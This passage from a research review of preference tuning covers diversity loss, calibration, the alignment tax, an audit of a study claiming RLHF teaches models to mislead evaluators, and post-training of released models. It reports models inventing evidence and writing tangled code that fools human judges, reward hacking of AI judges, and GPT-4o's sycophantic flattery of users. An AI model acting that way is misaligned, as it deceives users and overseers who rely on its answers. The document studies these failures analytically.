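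Diversity fell most with artificial preference data. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write news summaries, then labeled these as preferred and the original summaries as rejected. Diversity fell to 0.07–0.08 with DPO and the other methods that train on stored answers. It was 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO, which learned from a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs. About 10% of the trained model's summaries followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" whether the subject was a Greek island or soccer. This was close to the larger model's own rate, compared with 0.2% for human-written summaries. The win rates were among the highest in the study.

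### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known recent work on sameness, Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto, word for word. The study didn't measure models before tuning. Jiang and colleagues don't know what caused the similarity, but suggest shared training data or training on other models' output.

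In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same question will resemble each other. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short, literary sentences about time. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The 2025 figure for all pairs was 61%, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

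The models repeat themselves. In the original data, 90% of 2,150 metaphors about time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are less varied than people's or repeat a human cliché about as often as people do.

### How preferences narrow the answers

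Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more predictable answer more helpful. They measured predictability by the probability that a pretrained model gave the text. If the reward contains a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for predictable text, then among equally good answers the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is

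$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a model outputs one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. If $\alpha$ is zero, the split stays at 60% to 40%. The objective therefore favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers only if the data do.

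The strength of the effect is less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, these estimates would put $\gamma$ near 7. But they fitted $\alpha$ to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent $\alpha$ is about 0.006 and $\gamma$ is about 1.06. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the raters' preference for predictable text may be justified.

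The objective can still narrow answers when people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one joke to another, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward 0.41 points higher. If the reference model told the two jokes equally often, exact training with a beta of 0.1 would produce a model that tells the preferred joke 98% of the time. With a beta of 1, the trained model would tell it 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

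A stronger KL penalty should therefore preserve more variety, and a strong enough one would restore the SFT model's level. Kirk and colleagues instead found that higher penalties produced less varied and generally worse summaries. The exact solution can't explain this, so the cause is presumably in how PPO reached its result. Diversity can also fall without preference data. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

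A before-and-after test also can't show whether a model has lost an ability or just stopped using it by default. Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly found that models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the distribution they were supposed to follow. Much of the variety is evidently still in the model, and users who can change their prompts can recover some of it.

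### Calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 answers are correct, it is well calibrated, and if only 60 are, it is overconfident.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

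Training can worsen calibration without changing accuracy if it makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Say a model gives its first choice 70% and its second 30%, and its first choice is right 70% of the time. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities, as a $\gamma$ of 2 would do, turns them into 84% and 16%. The model still picks the same answers and is right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident. The same mechanism narrows the choice of jokes, so worse calibration and lower diversity may partly share a cause.

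The GPT-4 result can't confirm that explanation, because post-training included several steps and the report doesn't give separate measurements for each. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews competing explanations. One is that instruction tuning and synthetic data cause the damage. Another is that preference optimization causes it by pushing probability away from alternative answers that may be correct. If the first is right, much of the damage could occur before any preference tuning.

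Newer papers still describe post-trained models as overconfident, but they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, citing the GPT-4 report. Its more recent evidence is that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. That part of the problem has little to do with preference data or the KL penalty. The paper also attributes overconfidence partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since a model with any chance of guessing right then scores better on average by guessing.

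Reasoning models have a related problem when they state their confidence in words or numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they start with a narrow range of stated confidence, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. It proposes an extra round of SFT that teaches a model to base its stated confidence on its own sampled attempts. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to overconfidence. But a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities, so these results don't show whether newer models still have the flaw that OpenAI measured in 2023.

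### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at some standard tasks, including answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They called this loss an "alignment tax" because it came from training the model to be more useful to the people who rated it.

Their fix, PPO-ptx, combines updates that raise the reward with updates that train the model to predict text from its original pretraining data. This greatly reduced the losses, and labelers liked the answers just as much. Since the preference data and the KL penalty stayed in place, most of the losses must have come from leaving pretraining data out of the tuning, which is a choice developers can change.

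The alignment tax also depended on model size. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, reposted in HackerNoon's *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance*, averaged scores on seven language benchmarks. RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of larger ones when the models saw no worked examples. GPT-4 scored equally well on exams before and after RLHF, which also fits the idea that large models lose little ability on this kind of test. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

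Some researchers still treat the tax as a current problem, but they don't all measure it the same way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the final model's score from the pretrained model's, while *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts it from the reference model's. Suppose a model scores 60 after pretraining, 57 after SFT and 58 after DPO, with the SFT model as the reference. The first method gives a tax of two points and the second a gain of one. A loss measured by the first method could come entirely from SFT.

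Results also depend on the preference data and the loss function. Ivison and colleagues' DPO models ended up above or below their starting score depending on the dataset. One of Karouzos and colleagues' safety tests shows the effect of the loss function. After SFT on a larger model's answers, OLMo 3 7B gave safe responses to 95.6% of prompts about violence. DPO on the artificial preference data then cut this to 63.1%, whereas KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 95% even after DPO. Neither the data nor DPO alone can therefore explain the drop, which apparently came from using DPO on that particular model.

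Another weakness of before-and-after tests is that any additional training can change a model's skills. A fairer baseline is a second model that receives the same amount of other training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used such a baseline and replaced 5% of the reinforcement learning data with alignment-focused data in the other run. The model trained on the alignment data scored higher than the baseline on science questions (76.2% against 71.5%), contest mathematics (71.0% against 66.2%) and software tasks (30.5% against 23.4%). Gains this large from such a small change may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs, but the results give no sign that alignment training reduced these skills compared with the training it replaced. Both models could still have lost skills they had before reinforcement learning began.

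## Code audits and reruns of published experiments

The claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people also rests on a before-and-after comparison, which measured both the model and the people evaluating it. In a careful human study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators judged a model's answers less accurately after the model went through RLHF than before. But Chandna and colleagues later read the training code and found that much of the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

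### The human study

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs, then trained both with PPO.

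They used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other, a more general model, was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so programs were rewarded for passing the problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts in the main study at 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

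For each task, evaluators judged both models' answers to 250 questions or problems. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which model had produced an answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
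|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any setting. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The last column covers only items that both models got wrong, about 100 per task, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, which all three exceed. The programming result is the least secure because it depends on ten evaluators, and a test comparing each evaluator's error rates before and after gave a p-value of 0.049.

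Evaluators' comments gave some idea of what had changed. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program for the same problem.

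### What the training code did

Chandna and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with AI feedback, and began by running the original code for the questions with the general reward model. Their training curves matched the published ones, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The SFT checkpoint that the original team supplied already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which is hard to explain if the model was using the stories.

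The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code could have kept far more of each story. The auditors gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases. If a perfect reader could answer 12% of the questions and had to guess on the other 88%, it would score 12% plus half of 88%, or 56%. A model trained this way had almost no room to answer more questions correctly, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about RLHF.

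The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

Wen and colleagues had checked their code by training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the main training. But this check replaced the reward model with an answer key, so it could not expose a problem with the reward model's input.

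Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these choices, which is nearly right. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader would probably have taken the omission for shorthand.

The code for the programming task had a milder version of the problem. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited the programs to the same length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The auditors did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

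### The rerun with full stories

For the corrected run, the auditors switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and argued afterwards. A third run kept the new model and prompts but again truncated the stories and withheld them from the reward model.

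| Run | Story | Accuracy before PPO | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 | Full for both | 49% | 72% |
| Partly corrected, Llama 3.1 | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | – | close to chance |

In the corrected run, accuracy rose along with reward. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before naming a choice, so learning to finish its answers may explain some of the improvement. But finishing answers can't alone account for a final score 22 points above guessing. The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly.

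The cause of the misleading behavior is less clear. Chandna and colleagues, who define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, write that the reward hacking in their simulation was "entirely due to" the two problems with the stories. Their third run contradicts this, because it had both problems and accuracy did not fall. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed. One of those prompts told the reward model to distrust any quotation that a checker could not find in the story, which would reduce the reward for invented evidence.

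The third run also gives reason for concern about RLHF. If reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, as seems to have happened, the model was learning to get higher scores from its judge without becoming more correct. That is close to the 2024 paper's claim, but only a human study could show whether those answers would also have fooled people. The auditors ran no human study, and they reran only one of the three settings.

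### What is left of the claim

The original team replied that the flaws were deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text, and they pointed to earlier studies in which human judges could not read the whole story. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

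The point about truncation fairly describes what can go wrong in practice. The point about the reward model is weaker, because a person with three minutes and the passage on screen can search for a quotation, as the evaluators in this study could, while a reward model without the passage can't check anything. Chandna and colleagues note that judges in the earlier studies who lacked the full story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The paper also described its setup as a "standard RLHF pipeline", so readers had no reason to think it was deliberately simulating poor supervision.

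The audit did not overturn the human data, which show that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. The study is still a good demonstration that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce persuasive errors. But the question-answering results no longer support the claim that *ordinary* RLHF does this. The programming result is better supported, although its reward came from two automatic tests, so it isn't a typical case of RLHF either. The auditors accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. The 2024 paper doesn't provide an estimate of how large the effect is when the model and its judge have the information they need.

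### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization work

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) successfully reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, the forerunner of InstructGPT, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each. They also documented 25 details of the data and training, which is useful in itself as a list of what had to be right for the reproduction to succeed.

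Details that sound trivial can distort a comparison of methods. For example, programmers often use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to pad a batch. Training ignores padding, and therefore the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop. Researchers could easily mistake the resulting long answers for an effect of RLHF. The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end marker, so Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that never reached one. When a post was too long, they removed its last paragraph rather than cutting it off mid-sentence. OpenAI's paper and code differed on how to initialize the reward model, and Huang and colleagues followed the code.

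With these details in place, larger models produced better summaries, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and PPO beat SFT at every summary length. The models and the judge differed from those in the original work, so these results confirm the trend more than they confirm OpenAI's exact numbers.

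Two of the four runs with the smallest model earned more reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These two models had started running words together without spaces ("Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme"). A team that trained with only one seed could have reported either a success or a collapse.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes and with every seed, DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on held-out comparisons than an ordinary reward model. This is another sign that the theoretical equivalence between the two doesn't hold in actual training.

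### Different seeds, identical runs

Li found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on school math with each of three seeds. The seed was supposed to determine the order of the training examples, but Li's software never passed it to the PyTorch component that shuffles them, which defaults to a seed of zero. The three runs were therefore identical and couldn't show how much the score varies with the seed.

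A bug like this makes results look far more certain than they are. Significance tests compare the gap between two methods with the variation among runs of each method. If there is no variation, even a gap of a tenth of a point looks statistically significant.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. Their ranking stayed the same, but some scores moved a good deal:

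| Method | Score with the bug | Three scores after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% |

DPO and SimPO both scored higher with the bug than in any of the three later runs, SimPO by almost five points on average. That difference is larger than most of the gaps that papers on DPO variants report.

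According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 losses in the sweep had identical final training losses on all five seeds, which is what the bug would produce. But in the results table, every method's accuracy varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. The appendix remark may date from before the fix. Li released the raw outputs, so someone could check.

### One bug in many papers

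The seed bug hid variation between runs, but it did not systematically favor new methods. Bugs that weaken only the baseline are more dangerous, because they make a new method look better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two such bugs behind a series of papers on mathematical reasoning. Those papers had reported that blending SFT with reinforcement learning works better than doing SFT first and reinforcement learning second.

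The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library used by many training programs. To save memory, software often processes a batch in several slices and adds up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model). Since September 2024, DeepSpeed had silently discarded all but the first slice under one common memory-saving option. The smaller bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. Fixing both raised the SFT baseline's average from 48.3 to 54.0, which matched an independent implementation.

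The blended methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug did not affect them. With a correct baseline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on math, compared with 53.2 for the best blended method. These experiments did not use human preferences, but Limozin and colleagues note that the bug also affected TRL, a popular library for DPO. It could have weakened some preference-tuning results too.

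### What an audit adds, and why there are few

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the 2024 paper's result from the published code, then found the line that cut the stories short. If another team had instead trained Llama 3.1 on full stories and found that RLHF made it more accurate, the result would have conflicted with the paper, but nobody could have said why, and the original team could reasonably have pointed to the different model. An audit can identify a cause, whereas a fresh experiment usually adds one more result to a disagreement. New experiments are still needed to show how common an effect is elsewhere.

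The audit would have been more conclusive if it had changed one thing at a time. For example, the auditors could have kept Llama 2 and given it close to 4,096 tokens of each story instead of 482. The main obstacle was limited computing power. Each run with full stories occupied eight A100 processors for about three days. The auditors could do only one run at a time, and often waited days for the machines to test a script. One such run took about 576 processor-hours, more than twice what Li needed for the entire study of about 240 runs, though Li used faster processors. The project began during a 2024 internship, and the auditors say that their limited budget contributed to the delay in publication.

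In verl, a widely used reinforcement learning framework, two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves by default, according to its documentation page *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*. An auditor whose curve differs slightly from the published one therefore can't tell at first whether a bug or chance caused the difference. The framework now has an option that removes this variation.

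Audits also depend on what the original researchers release. Wen and colleagues published their code and a checkpoint, and without these nobody would have noticed the 482-token limit. But the release didn't include the code for SFT, which the auditors had to rewrite from a description. Papers published without any such materials can't be audited this way, so a paper with a known bug isn't necessarily less reliable than one that nobody has been able to check.

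## Evidence from released models

A developer releasing a model has to choose among methods that researchers disagree about, and some developers publish what they chose and why. The choice is weak evidence of a method's quality because it also depends on cost, the data developers already have and the software they can get to work. The tests they ran before choosing are more useful evidence.

OpenAI made InstructGPT, Meta made the Llama models, and Hugging Face made Zephyr. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, Nemotron from NVIDIA, and Beam from the startup Reflection AI.

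| Model | Date | Preference method | Training | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | PPO | Online | People |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Best-of-n, then PPO | Online | People |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | DPO | Offline | GPT-4 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO | New answers in each of six rounds | People |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, length-normalized | Offline, with some of the model's own answers | GPT-4o |
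| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | DPO | Offline | Mostly the size of the model that wrote each answer; GPT-4.1 for some pairs |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | GRPO | Online | A reward model trained on human comparisons and synthetic safety data |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Reinforcement learning of a separate teacher model | Online | A similar reward model, with newly collected preferences |
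| Beam | November 2026 | Reinforcement learning of a separate teacher model | Online | AI judges, and reward models calibrated to human judgments |

From Tülu 3 onward, every model in the table also went through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. GRPO became popular for this kind of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) calls it a standard component of post-training and cites DeepSeek's 2025 reports. American developers also used other Chinese models in post-training. Qwen models generated most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, NVIDIA based its reward model on Qwen, and Kimi K3 generated much of the reasoning data for Nemotron 3.5's SFT.

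### Meta's reasons for choosing DPO

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta says it chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys rules like a word limit. Meta gives no scores with these reasons and does not describe how it tuned PPO, so its PPO runs may have had the same sort of problems that Xu and colleagues had to fix.

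Meta's procedure for Llama 3 also went well beyond the 2023 version of DPO by using a reward model and regularly refreshed answers, both of which DPO is supposed to work without. In each round, annotators compared answers from two recent models and rated how strongly they preferred one, and Meta discarded comparisons where the preference was weak. It trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and used those answers for SFT. Then it ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, because their answers were most like what the current model would write.

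Meta also changed the DPO loss, leaving out formatting tokens such as the one that ends a turn. Because both answers in a pair contain these tokens, DPO trains the model to make them more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict was making models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. It also added a small term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, partly to keep that answer from becoming less probable. Tang and colleagues also saw preferred answers become less probable in much smaller models.

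### What the Tülu 3 team tried first

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports its models' scores. To make preference pairs, the researchers collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o grade them. They paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model, far fewer than the million in Lambert's account.

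Before settling on a method, the team tested several on an early SFT model:

| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model, but it was also run the most times. Cutting its training from three passes over the data to one raised its score by 3.9 points, more than twice its final lead over PPO. Plain DPO was run only once, with three passes, so it might have improved just as much with one. This test was a sensible way to pick a recipe, but it is weak evidence about which loss is best.

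In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team says more tuning could well have raised PPO's score. It had trained PPO's reward model only once, and the preference data came from a mix it had developed by running DPO, which probably favored DPO. The team concluded that DPO was more efficient, and these results support that.

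The team also had five AI models label answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The resulting DPO models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of labeler barely mattered. In another test, the team took prompts from existing preference datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and AI labels. DPO worked better on the new data. The gain is encouraging for AI feedback, but either the new answers or the new labels could explain it.

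After DPO, the team trained the models with PPO on about 30,000 math and instruction-following prompts, and a program scored the responses. The smaller model's score on school math rose from 84.3 to 87.6, but its overall average rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The larger model's average rose from 75.9 to 76.0.

Overoptimization also appeared here, even though no learned reward model was involved. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. A program that checks every answer correctly can still be a poor proxy, because training can improve the skills it checks at the expense of others.

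The institute later moved this stage from PPO to GRPO. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) lists Tülu 3.1 as a GRPO model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same switch for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. GRPO has no critic, so the team no longer needed a reward model to initialize one.

### Olmo 3's pairs without a judge

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) labeled most of the preference data in *Olmo 3* without comparing the answers. For each pair, they took one answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and another from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred.

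Ettinger and colleagues tested whether imitation would have worked as well as DPO. Their SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the larger Qwen model's answers lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This limits Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating a strong teacher works as well as AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues' models had been trained on relatively little good SFT data, whereas Olmo 3 had already been trained on a lot of it. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the Qwen answers were no longer good enough for Olmo 3 to improve by imitating them.

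It also suggests when stored answers can work. Tang and colleagues got little from pairs in which both answers came from the same strong model. Similarly, Ettinger and colleagues got worse results when they updated the Tülu 3 method with a better judge and better models. They think the two answers in each pair had become too similar. Deliberately including weak models and rejecting the worst answer fixed the problem. They did not compare this recipe with online DPO, though, so their result doesn't show that a large contrast between answers can replace fresh ones.

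DPO was also useful preparation for reinforcement learning. In a test with one run per method, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 71.9, and adding DPO between the two raised this to 74.1. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version, the final reinforcement learning stage raised the score on a difficult math contest from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8.

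Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and report that this did not cause overoptimization. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Training on a mix of tasks probably helped too, since it kept chat scores high, while training on instruction-following rules alone lowered them.

The team still treated length bias as a problem. It found that its GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers and that larger models wrote longer ones, so training on either kind of pair made the model wordy. For chat data, it kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

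### Human preferences inside an AI judge

NVIDIA combined human and AI feedback to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to turn a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model into a reward model. Much of the data for this step consisted of human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The reward model reasons about two answers before scoring them, and it scores new answers throughout Nemotron's training. NVIDIA cites earlier work which found that reward models that reason first generalize better than ordinary ones and are harder to exploit. Later results from Raychev and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for story writing.

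In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 answers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA instead compared each new answer with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, which would take only 16. Both recipes also discourage unnecessary length, partly to save tokens and not only to counter biased judges.

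Reflection AI had to change a reward that its model had learned to exploit, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An AI judge gave factual answers one of five grades, depending on whether they were right and how confident they sounded. The model could exploit this because the judge had to infer confidence from the wording. Reflection switched to three grades: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

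Reflection also found a way to predict how much each part of the reward would rise during training. It fitted one constant on a single run, and across 318 runs the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The method is useful for planning, but it predicts only the proxy reward, not when true quality starts to fall.

### Why a popular method may not be the best one

DPO needs less compute than PPO or GRPO, which is enough to explain much of its popularity. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that generating answers is the main bottleneck in PPO and GRPO. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate answers and eight to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. A small team might reasonably choose DPO even if it knew that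 PPO would give slightly better results.

The available data matters too, because Meta could pay for new human comparisons in every round, while most open projects relied on public datasets and AI labels. A new release also changes many things at once. For example, Llama 3 had more pretraining data than Llama 2 and different SFT data, so its better scores can't be credited to DPO.

The leading closed developers disclose too little to settle whether PPO beats DPO. In 2024, when DPO dominated open models, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* reported that people had privately said PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", but noted that nobody had said which tests this average covered. In a public comparison, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led by only 0.7 points. Without details, the private figure is little more than a rumor, though it could reflect better engineering or different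 tasks.

Adoption of a method is better evidence that it works than that it outperforms the alternatives. Llama 3 showed that DPO could train a model with 405 billion parameters, and many Tülu and Olmo models showed that training on AI preference labels could produce a competent chatbot. Neither result shows that PPO or human labels would have done worse.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

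The clearest public case of overoptimization in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone. If user ratings count half as much, the totals are 1.10 for the frank answer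 and 1.15 for the flattering one, so training starts to favor flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT‑4o update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for delaying a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

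The episode supports the lesson of the laboratory experiments and shows why overoptimization is hard to notice. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their evaluator and reward models on the same comparisons.

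However, it does not support the formulas. OpenAI did not publish rewards, KL divergences or results from successive versions that anyone could plot as a curve. OpenAI had also changed what it was rewarding, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so optimizing too hard may not have been the cause.

The signal also differed. A paid annotator usually compares two answers to someone else's question, under instructions about what to look for, whereas a ChatGPT user rates one answer, often about their own life, and may rate it highly because they enjoy being agreed with. A reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly could therefore still have rewarded flattery. Gao and colleagues' simulation did not include this kind of error.

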